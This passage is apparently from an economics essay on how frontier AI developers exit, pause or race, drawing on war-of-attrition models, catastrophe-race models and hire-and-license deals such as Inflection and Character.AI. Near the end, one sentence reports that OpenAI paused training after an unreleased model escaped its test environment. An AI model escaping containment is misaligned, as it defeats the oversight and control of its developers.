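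This order depends on demand falling and on firms being able to foresee how it will fall. If demand is uncertain enough, the larger firm may outlast the smaller one. The order also depends on unit costs being similar, because strong economies of scale can keep the larger firm in the market longer. Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples suggest that the larger firm may need a surprisingly big cost advantage to outlast the smaller one.

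In this model, firms must also produce at full capacity or not at all. In *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (1990), Ghemawat and Nalebuff let firms reduce their capacity gradually. The large firm then shrinks first instead of leaving, until it is the size of its smaller rival. It has more to gain from cutting output because the resulting rise in price applies to everything it still sells.

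Evidence from real industries is mixed. *Exit from Declining Industries* (Lieberman, 1990) examined 30 chemical products and found that most of the firms that left were small. But among plants of the same size, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close. This fits the version with gradual cuts better than the one in which large firms leave outright.

Frontier AI does not meet the main condition, falling demand, because revenue at the leading developers is growing fast. A modeller therefore can't use the theory to argue that the largest developer will leave first. The assumption of equal unit costs is also doubtful, since some developers design their own chips. The all-or-nothing assumption may be partly true, because a developer can cut its spending but still needs a minimum amount of compute to train a competitive model. The theory would become more relevant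 if free models permanently reduced what customers would pay for closed ones, but even then the large developers could probably shrink before they had to leave.

If demand did start to fall, a modeller could borrow from *Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi, 2013), which extends Fudenberg and Tirole's model to more than two firms and applies it to American cinemas. Takahashi had many cases to compare because cinemas operated in many separate local markets. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers in what is close to a single world market, so there are far too few exits to estimate the model in the same way.

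### A shakeout among many firms

With more than two firms, some of the surplus firms may leave without a fight. Levin considers several firms competing for a smaller number of places, where each firm knows only what a place is worth to itself and stops paying once it leaves. If five developers compete for two places, two leave almost immediately and the other three fight until one gives up. A developer that expects to leave while there are still two or more firms too many can't win by waiting a little longer, so it leaves early to save money. By this reasoning, the costly part of a shakeout involves only one firm more than the market can support.

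Levin's model takes the number of places as given. Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, explain where that number comes from. They also explain why exits can be spread over a long period during a shakeout, the phase in a young industry when most firms leave and a few large ones remain. In their model, small firms have high production costs and large firms have low ones. Anyone can enter as a small firm, and any firm can leave. Each small firm has the same constant chance per unit of time, λ, of an innovation that makes it large. The innovation could be a cheaper way to produce or a much better product.

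Profits fall as the number of firms rises, and each new large firm takes business from everyone else. Eventually, another small firm would expect to lose money by entering, even counting its chance of becoming large. This condition determines how many large firms the industry ends up with. Beraja and Buera assume that large firms never leave, so the industry then stays in that state.

Before then, small firms may be in a war of attrition. Suppose there are N of them, each losing k per quarter. Let L be the value of becoming large and W the value of staying small with one fewer small rival. If one small firm's success makes the others worthless, as it often does in this model, a small firm is indifferent between staying and leaving when

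k = λL + (N − 1)ηW

where η is the rate at which each of the others quits. The left side is the cost of staying. The right side is the chance of becoming large plus the chance that a rival leaves. Rearranging gives

η = (k − λL) / ((N − 1)W)

With two firms and no innovation, this becomes k/V again. The chance of becoming large makes firms more patient because it offsets part of their losses.

In an invented example, three small developers each lose $2 billion a quarter, and if one quit, the remaining two would each lose $1 billion. Each has a 2% chance per quarter of an innovation that would make the developer worth $60 billion. At an interest rate of 1% a quarter, W, the value of being one of the two remaining developers, is (0.02 × 60 − 1)/(0.01 + 2 × 0.02) = $4 billion. Each developer therefore quits at a rate of (2 − 1.2)/(2 × 4) = 0.1 per quarter. On average, it takes just under three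 quarters for one of them to leave or innovate, and the first event is five times as likely to be an exit as an innovation. After an exit, the other two stay and wait for an innovation, whereas after an innovation the other two leave immediately.

An industry in this model can lose firms one at a time and then several at once, and the number of firms can rise again before this shakeout. A firm that enters late faces more large rivals, but if it succeeds, it has a shorter wait before the small firms leave and free up their customers. When the expected gain from their departure is large enough, entry is strongest just before the industry concentrates. A wave of new AI developers is therefore not proof that the field will stay crowded.

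How sudden the shakeout is depends on the cost gap between small and large firms. If there is no gap, innovation changes nothing and the number of firms stays constant. If the gap is very large, small firms sell almost nothing, so they barely affect one another's current profits and stay only for the chance of becoming large. Suppose each small firm loses $1 billion a quarter however many there are, and again has a 2% chance of success. All of them stay as long as success is worth more than $50 billion. Once there are enough large firms to push the value below that, the small firms all leave together. In Beraja and Buera's numerical examples, a twofold gap in unit costs is enough to produce this sudden exit.

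The model is a good starting point for medium-sized developers, which often have small revenues and stay for the chance of much larger ones. But it assumes success is permanent, while the best open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months. In the basic version, small firms also can't improve their chances by spending more. Beraja and Buera allow this in an extension and find that the order of events can then permanently affect the industry's structure. In one example with two small firms, if one leaves before either innovates, the survivor has the market to itself and never innovates. If one innovates before either leaves, the industry ends up with two large firms. In another extension, innovation becomes easier once other firms have done it, and a large cost gap still produces a sudden shakeout.

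Beraja and Buera use the model to argue that governments can often wait before subsidising small firms. To measure the gap between small and large firms, they use data from Venture Scanner, which tracks venture-funded firms, and divide the firms into 155 digital and AI industries. In the median industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size is about 40 times as large as one at the 10th. This ratio is above 35 in more than 80% of the industries and reaches 120 in a few. For American carmakers, it was 33 when the number of firms peaked. In nearly all the digital and AI industries, the number of active firms had peaked only recently, so most of any shakeout was still to come.

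The difference between 40 and 33 is too small to support a strong conclusion. Venture Scanner reports employment in only five bands, and Beraja and Buera use the midpoint of each. The top band runs from 251 to 10,000 employees, so firms with 300 and 9,000 employees count as the same size. For cars, they use vehicles sold. If large firms produce more per employee, as they do in the model, employment understates the gap in output among digital and AI firms. On the other hand, the car data contain about 55 firms at the peak, while another source lists about 275. Many of the missing firms were small, and including them would probably raise the ratio for cars above 33.

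The data are even less informative about frontier developers. They cover only firms that have received venture capital, which leaves out laboratories that grew up inside large companies, such as Meta's. A category such as deep learning and machine learning also contains many firms that never train a frontier model. The firm at the 90th percentile may be an ordinary software company, so the ratio doesn't measure the gap between the leading laboratory and the fifth. Headcount is also a poor measure of size here, because developers with similar staff numbers can have very different amounts of compute. A modeller of the frontier would do better to estimate the cost gap directly, for instance from what different developers pay to reach the same capability.

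### Backers with deep pockets

In all these models, firms can keep losing money for as long as they want. Real firms can run out of cash, which can reverse the order of exit. Suppose an independent developer loses $1 billion a quarter and has enough cash for eight quarters. A rival that belongs to a large technology group loses $3 billion a quarter and has unlimited funding. The prize is worth $20 billion to each firm, and both know all of this.

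The group would accept up to 20/3 (about 6.7) quarters of losses to be sure of winning. From early in the second quarter, the independent's last possible exit date is close enough that the group will certainly stay, so the independent has no reason to continue past that point. But then the group has to wait only a little over one quarter from the start, which it will certainly do. The independent therefore leaves immediately, even though its losses are a third of the group's. Giving the independent more cash adds steps to the argument but doesn't change the result. Levin makes the general point that a player who is sure to run out of resources at a known date does best to leave at the beginning.

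This result depends on investors refusing to put in more money. If they knew that the independent had lower costs, they could promise it enough funding to outlast the group, and a binding promise might make the group leave instead. Investors may refuse because they can't tell an efficient developer from an inefficient one, or because they doubt that the prize exists. Nobody knows exactly when a developer will run out of money, since it may raise more. Anthropic's stock-market listing publicly moved that date much further away, so its rivals could take the change into account.

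Backing can matter even when no firm is about to run out of cash. Levin adds a small chance that a player will never quit. A developer whose parent company regards AI as essential might be such a player. Suppose two firms each lose $2 billion a quarter competing for a $20 billion prize, and rivals think there is a 5% chance that the first will never quit and a 1% chance that the second won't. In the only equilibrium, the second firm quits immediately 80% of the time. If it stays, the first firm raises its estimate of the chance that the second will never quit from 1% to 5%, and the two then fight on equal terms.

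The same small doubt removes the odd result for firms with unequal prizes. Suppose the prizes are again $40 billion and $20 billion, and each firm has a 1% chance of never quitting. The firm with the smaller prize quits immediately 90% of the time, whereas without the doubt it won two times out of three. A modeller should therefore be wary of any prediction that requires everyone to be certain that every firm will eventually quit.

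Cash also affects which firms survive long enough to become large. A small developer with a 2% chance of an innovation each quarter has about a 15% chance of getting one before its money runs out if it has cash for two years, and a 33% chance if it has cash for five. Beraja and Buera's small firms are equally likely to succeed because none of them has a cash limit. Once some firms have one, the survivors will tend to be the better-funded firms, even if they were no better at research.

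The backer with the most money may not be the last to leave if it also has the best alternative use for its chips. Google, for example, could rent other developers the chips that Google DeepMind uses. When chips are scarce, that forgone rent makes staying more expensive, even for a company that could easily afford the losses. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the cost of staying can be income the firm could have earned by doing something else, and in Oprea and colleagues' experiment, players behaved much the same whether they faced direct losses or gave up income.

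## Modelling a firm that stops because the technology is dangerous

A developer that can afford to keep racing may still want to stop because it thinks further progress is too dangerous, but perhaps only if its rivals stop too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also preferred a joint slowdown but doubted that anyone could enforce one. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask how far such firms would go before stopping.

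In a commercial war of attrition, each firm wants its rival to leave so that it can take over the market. When the technology is dangerous, each firm also wants its rival to stop because the rival's research could destroy them both.

### A race with a shared disaster

The model has two identical firms that develop at the same fixed speed, so a firm's level of technology is the time it has spent developing. Each firm decides when to stop developing and cannot restart, but it keeps selling the technology it has. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's.

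While either firm is developing the technology, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The hazard of this disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology advances. It disappears once both firms have stopped developing, because Fudenberg and Koh assume the danger comes from developing the technology and not from using it. The firms care about the disaster only because it would end their profits.

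Once its rival has stopped, a firm that develops for a little longer raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It should continue only while the percentage gain per year exceeds the hazard, which is the yearly risk of that loss. Fudenberg and Koh assume that this gain is at least as large when the rival is more advanced, and derive a floor and a ceiling for the frontier. The floor is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never got past the starting point. The ceiling is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it thought the rival's technology would stay at its current level. While the rival is still developing, this belief makes the firm too optimistic about its future profits, so the ceiling is a generous limit.

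Backward induction shows why neither firm goes past the ceiling. If one firm stops once both have reached it, the other faces a competitor whose technology is frozen, so it gains nothing by continuing and stops too. Either firm can therefore end the danger by stopping, without falling behind. A firm would not benefit from continuing even if the other's technology stayed where it was, and it would benefit even less if the other were also advancing. The frontier always reaches the floor because the last firm to stop has at least as much to gain from progress as a monopolist.

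In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by an amount that grows at a rate of 30% for each year of its own development. Firms that are level split the market, and a firm one year ahead has 73% of it. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. For a firm that is level with its rival, progress raises profits at a rate of 80% a year, of which 50 points come from taking the rival's customers. The ceiling is where the hazard also reaches 80%:

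0.2 · e^(0.4t) = 0.8, so t = ln 4 / 0.4 ≈ 3.5 years

A monopolist would stop after 1.9 years. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these values, both firms continue until the ceiling. The chance that a disaster has happened by then is 78%, compared with 44% by the time the monopolist stops. A race can therefore be very dangerous even if firms always stop by some ceiling. If each firm also counted harm to other people as equal to the value of its own business, it would treat the hazard as twice as high, and the ceiling would fall to 1.7 years.

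If a small lead wins even more of the market, one firm may stop first, though the other also stops before reaching the ceiling. Because the firms are identical, the model doesn't determine which one stops first.

The argument extends to any number of firms. The last firm still racing prefers to stop, so the firm before it can stop knowing that the last will see this and stop too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first. But the ceiling can depend on the number of firms. With five level firms in the example above, each has only 20% of the market and more customers to win, so the ceiling rises to 4.3 years.

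The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when development does. An appendix to the paper considers a hazard that stays at its last level after everyone has stopped, as it might if models already in use could cause the disaster. Stopping then only prevents the hazard from rising further. A firm compares its percentage gain with the hazard's rate of increase divided by the sum of the hazard and the interest rate. In the example, this ratio never reaches 40% a year, so the 80% gain always exceeds it and there is no ceiling.

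### Late news and doubts about the rival

The backward induction relies on each firm seeing immediately that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the news arrives after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped first loses business to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues. Each firm would rather stop second, so past the ceiling they are in a war of attrition.

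Their illustrative values for this case are a 10% annual interest rate and a constant disaster hazard of 1 per year, so the average wait for a disaster is one year. A firm's profits grow at 50% a year while it develops and shrink at 25% a year while its rival does. The ceiling is then zero, and with instant news both firms would stop at the start. Each firm's future profits would then be worth 10 times its current yearly profit, compared with 1.2 times if both raced until disaster. If one firm stopped and its rival never did, the future profits of the firm that stopped would be worth 0.7 times its current yearly profit.

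With these values, racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if news takes at least 15 years on average to arrive, even though a disaster is likely within a year or two. A joint stop is worth so much more than racing that stopping first is worth trying even if the news will probably arrive too late. If the average delay is shorter than 15 years, every equilibrium ends in a stop. When the news is fast enough, the frontier passes the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

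Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. With an average delay of two years, the same values give three zones of trust.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Willing firms stop together at once, or nobody ever stops |
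| Above 17.4% | Willing firms can still stop at once, and certain racing until disaster is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle zone, a willing firm will stop if it expects a willing rival to stop at the same moment, but it will not stop first. In the top zone, stopping first is worth the risk if the rival would otherwise keep racing. Two willing firms could still race forever in this zone, but the probability is at most 4.4% if each gives the other a 50% chance of being willing.

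These thresholds are low only because the hazard is high. If the hazard were 0.6 per year instead of 1, the middle zone would disappear, and firms would race until disaster in every equilibrium unless the chance of a willing rival was at least 38%. Less dangerous technology makes racing more attractive, so a firm must be more confident that its rival is willing before it will stop.

More transparency can undermine a joint stop by letting firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped. Suppose the chance that a rival is willing to stop is 9.1%, which is just enough to support a joint stop when this news takes two years to arrive on average. If the average delay falls to 15 months, a firm loses less by racing on until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Both firms then prefer to wait for confirmation, and the joint stop is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only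 when the delay falls to about eight months.

When the technology is dangerous, a rival that might never quit can keep the other firm in the race, because a firm that leaves is still exposed to the disaster. In the commercial war of attrition, such a rival drove the other firm out early, because leaving saved that firm money.

### Pauses that firms can undo

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms restart after stopping. Each of two firms chooses a speed between zero and a maximum and can change it at any time, while safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is no danger while the frontier is within what safety research and institutions can handle. Beyond that point there is a hazard, which can grow as the frontier moves further ahead and which continues during a pause until safety catches up.

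The paper compares racing, in which both firms always develop at full speed, with pacing, in which they eventually keep the frontier level with safety. Suppose again that a firm's profits grow at 50% a year when it develops at full speed and shrink at 25% a year when its rival does. Safety advances at half the maximum speed, and the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains 12.5% a year (half of the difference between 50% and 25%). With a hazard below 12.5% a year, both firms do better by racing, and they cannot sustain pacing. A firm whose rival races no matter what gains 25% a year (half of 50%) by keeping up. With a hazard between 12.5% and 25%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 25%, pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing is not, because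 a firm would slow down even if its rival did not.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down first. The laggard develops at full speed until it catches up, and then both firms keep to the speed of safety. Capability therefore becomes less concentrated, and neither firm exits. A modeller who treats every deliberate stop as an exit would get both effects wrong.

Firms that can restart can also punish each other. They can agree to pace, and to race forever if either breaks the agreement. In the middle range of hazards, this threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium. But the threat works less well if firms can hide their progress until they release a model. With a 30% discount rate and a hazard of 20% a year, the firms in this example can sustain pacing if progress stays hidden for up to 4.5 years. With a hazard of 13%, the limit is less than three months, because racing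 is then only slightly worse than pacing and a short secret lead is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

Whether a firm can reverse a real stop depends on what it keeps. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh justify treating a stop as irreversible by the cost of rebuilding teams, infrastructure and organisation. A developer that kept paying its researchers and renting its chips could restart quickly, but one that let them go would have to win them back from its rivals, and an independent developer would also have to persuade investors to fund its return. Open-weight models make a return easier, since a firm could start from one that is only a few months behind the frontier, but it would still need staff and compute to get ahead.

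The length of the pause also matters. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before a follower that started six months behind overtakes it. The paper fits its model to a 12-month catch-up time, so the pause length is closer to an assumption than a finding. A modeller can reasonably treat a stop as irreversible if the firm would need longer to rebuild than the race is likely to last.

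### Staying in a race with a negative expected value

A firm may keep racing even when it expects to lose by doing so. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows this with two states that are deciding whether to deploy an AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The same reasoning can apply to firms. Let V be the value of the AI if it is safe, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each player in a disaster, I the cost of deployment, and S the share of V that goes to the player that deploys second. The payoffs are

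Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy first: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whichever player deploys first, so it cancels out when a player compares the two cases. Deploying first is better than letting the rival do so if V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), but it has a positive expected value only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region.

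Suppose the winner takes everything, so S is 0, the AI is safe with probability 0.8, a disaster costs each player 100, and deployment costs 10. The suicide region then covers AI values from 12.5 to 37.5. If the AI is worth 25, deploying first gives 20 − 20 − 10 = −10 and letting the rival go first gives −20, so deploying is the smaller loss. If a disaster costs 1,000 instead, the upper end of the region rises to 262.5 but the lower end stays at 12.5, so the bigger disaster does not deter anyone from deploying.

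The loss cancels out only because the rival deploys anyway and its AI is just as likely to be safe. Suppose instead that when one player stops, the other hurries less and takes more care, which raises the probability of safety to 0.9. Stopping then gives −10, the same as deploying. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, stopping gives −100 and deploying gives −190, so the player stops. The size of the disaster now affects the decision. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping has an even stronger effect, because a rival that sees it may stop too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), another model of two states that race or pause, argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

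But a developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals has an extra reason to stay, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If it thinks its rival's AI would be safe with a probability of only 0.7, the advantage of deploying first is 20 when the loss from a disaster is 100, and 110 when the loss is 1,000. The developers most afraid of a disaster could therefore be the least willing to leave. A prediction that danger will not slow a race may depend on whether the modeller lets one firm's decision to stop change what the others do.

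Sharing the prize can also eliminate the suicide region. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, the two thresholds meet at 62.5 if the second player gets 40% of the value. In general, the region exists only when (1 − 2S)(1 − π)D > SI. Tan's proof gives a different condition, which does not follow from the two thresholds.

### Deals in which the laggard stops

A leader could also offer a laggard something in return for stopping. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the laggard gives up research and the leader shares older discoveries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states similarly gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. In the model, two states race towards a decisive breakthrough without knowing how much more knowledge it will take. Either state's research may cause accidents that hurt both.

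Under the deal, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If one side breaks the deal, either both go back to racing or the laggard drops out, depending on the size of the gap. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents.

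If ordinary discoveries bring small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind stops without a deal. If they bring larger benefits, it may keep racing however far behind it is, and a deal may be possible only when the gap is intermediate. In one of the paper's examples, both firms accept the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When it is only one behind, the laggard would rather try to win, and when it is three or more behind, the leader is safe enough that it would rather not share. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the deal fails at every gap because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

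Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing knowledge works. The gap between the two grows while the laggard is idle, so the leader may eventually have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will return to the race before the payments end. The leader, expecting that, will stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning no payments are made at all. Cash works better in some other cases, particularly when discoveries are rare and payments would last a long time. A court might be able to enforce a single large payment between firms, which states can't rely on, but competition law could forbid paying a rival to leave the market.

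The knowledge-sharing deal depends on the laggard being able to re-enter the race. If its researchers leave and its chips go to someone else, the leader can stop sharing without starting a race. A laggard that wants the deal to last may therefore have to keep paying for a research team it has promised not to use. The deal can sometimes survive even if the laggard can do research in secret, for instance when accidents would do serious harm or the breakthrough is far away.

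### Losing staff and customers by stopping

For a model of exit, the most important omission in *Racing to Ruin* is any transfer from the firm that stops to the survivor. The firm that stops keeps its technology and loses profits only as its rival's technology improves. A real developer's customers might leave as soon as it announced that it would not release better models, and researchers who wanted to work at the frontier would have to go elsewhere.

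These losses make it harder for a firm to stop first. In the earlier example with a hazard of 1 per year, suppose the first firm to stop loses a fixed share of its profits permanently. The table shows how large this share can be before racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

| What the firm expects of its rival | Largest share of profits it can lose |
|---|---|
| It learns of the stop immediately and stops too | 88% |
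| It learns of the stop after two years on average and then stops | 64% |
| The same delay, with a 50% chance that it never stops | 41% |

It also matters where the customers of a firm that stops go. In the example where firms split a market, a survivor that gained all of its rival's customers would have none left to win. Its gain from progress would fall from 80% to 30% a year, and it would stop once the hazard exceeded 30%. But the firm that stopped first would lose all its profits. Neither firm would want to stop first, so racing until disaster would be an equilibrium even if each could see the other stop immediately. If the customers went to businesses outside the race instead, the first firm to stop would lose just as much, but the survivor could still win them.

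Staff who move to the survivor bring the news that their old employer has stopped, which shortens the delay before the survivor responds, but they also help it develop faster until then. If the survivor developed 50% faster with their help and still took two years on average to stop, stopping first would be worth 2.4 times the firm's current yearly profit instead of 3.2 times. The firm could then afford to lose only 51% of its profits instead of 64%.

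A faster survivor might also never stop, depending on the source of the hazard. If the danger comes from each step of progress, working faster raises the yearly gain and the yearly hazard by the same proportion, so the survivor stops at the same level of technology as before. If the hazard depends only on how long development continues, a survivor that became twice as fast would gain 100% a year from continuing. That would equal the hazard in this example, so the survivor would no longer have a reason to stop after its rival did.

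## Tracing where a departing firm's staff, chips and customers go

When a developer runs out of money, sells itself or chooses to stop, others can use most of what it had. Its exit concentrates the industry only to the extent that its staff, chips and customers go to firms that were already ahead. These three move for different reasons, so a single exit can concentrate compute while barely changing firms' shares of revenue.

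### The exit of Firm C

In the invented five-firm industry above, A has 40% of revenue, B 25%, C 15%, D 12% and E 8%, and the HHI is 2,658. Suppose C leaves.

| Where C's revenue goes | Shares of A, B, D and E (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| To the survivors in proportion to their size | 47.1, 29.4, 14.1, 9.4 | 3,367 |
| All to A | 55, 25, 12, 8 | 3,858 |
| Half each to D and E | 40, 25, 19.5, 15.5 | 2,846 |
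| All to one new firm, which then has 15% | 40, 25, 12, 8 | 2,658 |

C's exit adds 1,200 points to the HHI if A takes all of C's share, and fewer than 200 if D and E split it. A common default is to divide C's share among the survivors in proportion to their current shares, because this requires no other information. That gives an HHI of 3,367, but the HHI would be the same if C's customers stopped buying AI altogether, because the other firms would have the same revenue in a smaller market. A rise in the HHI after an exit therefore doesn't show that any survivor gained a customer.

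An exit can even lower the HHI. If three new firms each took a third of C's revenue, the index would fall to 2,508. If A left instead of C and the other four firms each ended up with 25%, it would fall to 2,500.

Now suppose the five firms' shares of compute and researchers match their shares of revenue. C leaves, A buys its chips, D and E split its customers, and its researchers start a new company together. The HHI is then 3,858 for compute, 2,846 for revenue and 2,658 for staff. A modeller therefore needs a separate transfer rule for each asset, giving the fraction that goes to each survivor, to new firms and to buyers outside the race.

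### Deals that take the people and leave the company

Several laboratories have left the race through hire-and-license deals. In these deals, a large technology company hires a laboratory's founders and many of its researchers and pays to license its technology, while the laboratory remains a separate company. *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era* counts at least six major such deals between March 2024 and July 2025.

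Inflection, which trained its own models and ran a chatbot called Pi, is the best-documented case. Microsoft announced in March 2024 that it had hired two of Inflection's co-founders and several other employees. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority investigated and concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that almost the whole team had moved. Microsoft paid $620 million for a licence from Inflection and about $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to take legal action over the hiring, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*.

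Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024, and Google with Character.AI that August. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) puts the price of the Character.AI deal at $2.7 billion. The price for Adept is less certain. Fast AI Jobs' *The Acqui-Hire Map* lists a licence fee of about $25 million plus hiring bonuses, but it also says Microsoft hired only about 70% of Inflection's staff.

Windsurf made an AI coding tool and was not a frontier developer, but its break-up shows how a firm's assets can go to different buyers. AIwire's *Cognition AI's Windsurf Buy Is Part of a Bigger Shift* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of Windsurf collapsed in July 2025. *'Coming from Behind'. Cognition, ElevenLabs & Amazon AWS* (Parekh, 2026) attributes the collapse to Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, which would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology too. Google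 hired the founders and part of the research team, and Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought what remained.

In May 2026, SpaceX, which owns the laboratory xAI, leased its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the terms. This was a partial retreat rather than an exit, because SpaceX was still training its next model at a second site, according to the company filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

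| Company, date and price | People | Technology | Compute | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024, $650 million | Almost all to Microsoft | Non-exclusive licence to Microsoft | Microsoft gained access to some clusters | Stayed with Inflection |
| Adept, June 2024, perhaps $25 million plus bonuses | Founders and about two-thirds of staff to Amazon | Models and datasets licensed to Amazon | None in the reported terms | None in the reported terms |
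| Character.AI, August 2024, $2.7 billion | Founders and core researchers to Google | Non-exclusive licence to Google | None in the reported terms | None in the reported terms |
| Windsurf, July 2025, $2.4 billion from Google | Founders and some researchers to Google, others to Cognition | Licence to Google, product to Cognition | None in the reported terms | To Cognition |
| SpaceX's laboratory, May 2026, $1.25 billion a month | Stayed | Stayed | Colossus 1 to Anthropic | Stayed |

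The large technology companies mostly paid for people and the right to use what they had built. Microsoft told the regulator that it had no interest in Pi's users because it already had a chatbot, Copilot. Smaller deals of this kind continue. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind agreed in May 2026 to pay about $100 million to license Contextual AI's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including the chief executive.

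Whether these deals strengthened the leader depends on how a modeller draws the boundaries between firms. In 2024, Google and Amazon were trying to catch up with OpenAI, so the researchers they hired may have narrowed the gap in capability. Microsoft is harder to classify. The regulator counted OpenAI's products as part of Microsoft's business because Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. On that view, Inflection's team joined the leader, but if Microsoft is treated as a separate developer, the team joined a challenger.

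The chance of such a deal also makes firms leave sooner. In the earlier war of attrition, two firms each lost $2 billion a quarter competing for a $20 billion prize, and each quit at a rate of 0.1 per quarter. Suppose each could sell its team and technology for $5 billion whenever it left. Winning would then be worth only $15 billion more than leaving, and at an interest rate of 1% a quarter, delaying the sale would cost another $0.05 billion each quarter. Each firm's quit rate would rise to 2.05/15, or about 0.14 per quarter, and the first exit would come after 3.7 quarters on average instead of five.

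### Staff

Senior researchers often move in groups. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) follows about 60 leading figures through some 40 organisations. At least eight senior people left OpenAI around the start of 2021 to found Anthropic. Another group from OpenAI later founded Thinking Machines Lab, and three of the lab's leaders returned to OpenAI together in January 2026.

According to the British regulator's decision on Inflection, hiring a whole group gave Microsoft a team with established projects and shared ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring the same people from different employers. A model in which each researcher chooses an employer independently will therefore tend to spread the staff too evenly across the surviving firms, when one of them may get nearly everyone.

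Pay and resources also affect where staff go. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines struggled to keep its researchers even after raising about $2 billion in July 2025. One co-founder left for Meta, which was reportedly offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Fletcher and Khan suggest that the three leaders may have returned to OpenAI because of better offers or its larger infrastructure and distribution.

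A modeller without information about individual researchers can use past hiring to estimate where they will go. Li and colleagues estimate that in the United States, a firm with twice as many past AI hires attracts about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other jobs. If past hires are proportional to the revenue shares in the example, A would get 48% of C's researchers, compared with 47% if they were split in proportion to revenue. Larger firms therefore gain only slightly more than a proportional share, at least in the broad market for AI skills that these data cover.

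This rule leaves out new firms, which can matter more than any transfer between existing ones. The group that left OpenAI in 2021 founded a competitor that now has more revenue than OpenAI. Starting a frontier laboratory has become much more expensive since then, so a modeller might reasonably assume that fewer groups will try, or that more of them will return to a large firm.

A laboratory that only paused could lose staff too. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online essay, argues that the researchers who train the most capable models would have little to do during a pause and could threaten to leave together for a competitor that had not paused. If they left, their knowledge would speed up the competitor's work. A laboratory that expected this would be reluctant to pause, and any that paused anyway would steadily lose people to those that didn't.

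The essay's remedies include warning staff early, offering them other projects and giving them several years of paid leave. A reader adds that companies should pay staff mainly in cash, because shares in future profits would lose much of their value in a pause. Another reader doubts that any of this would work for long, because new people would learn the same skills and AI could replace some of the researchers. A third thinks the problem is manageable because software companies often reorganise and only a few researchers would need new work.

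The essay's author claims no knowledge of how the laboratories work internally, and the record of departures only partly supports the argument. Fletcher and Khan find that researchers concerned with safety have tended to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures. A laboratory that paused for safety reasons might therefore attract some of these people while losing others. OpenAI's own pause offers a way to test this. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and had moved resources to safety work. That resembles the essay's advice to give researchers other projects, and comparing departures before and after August would show whether it was enough to keep them.

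### Compute

When a developer leaves the race, its compute returns to whoever owns or financed it. If the developer belongs to a technology group, the parent keeps the chips and can use them for other products or rent them out. If the developer rents its chips, it has to keep paying unless it finds someone to take over the contract. After the Microsoft deal, Inflection tried to give up some of its capacity and asked its cloud provider, CoreWeave, for a partial refund, according to the South China Morning Post.

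A cloud provider can then rent the chips to another developer. The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* reports that nine of the ten leading model providers use CoreWeave, so almost any survivor could take over a departing customer's capacity. TechRadar's *The 'AI economy is currently a closed loop'* reports that OpenAI took over a $12 billion agreement with CoreWeave when Microsoft pulled out.

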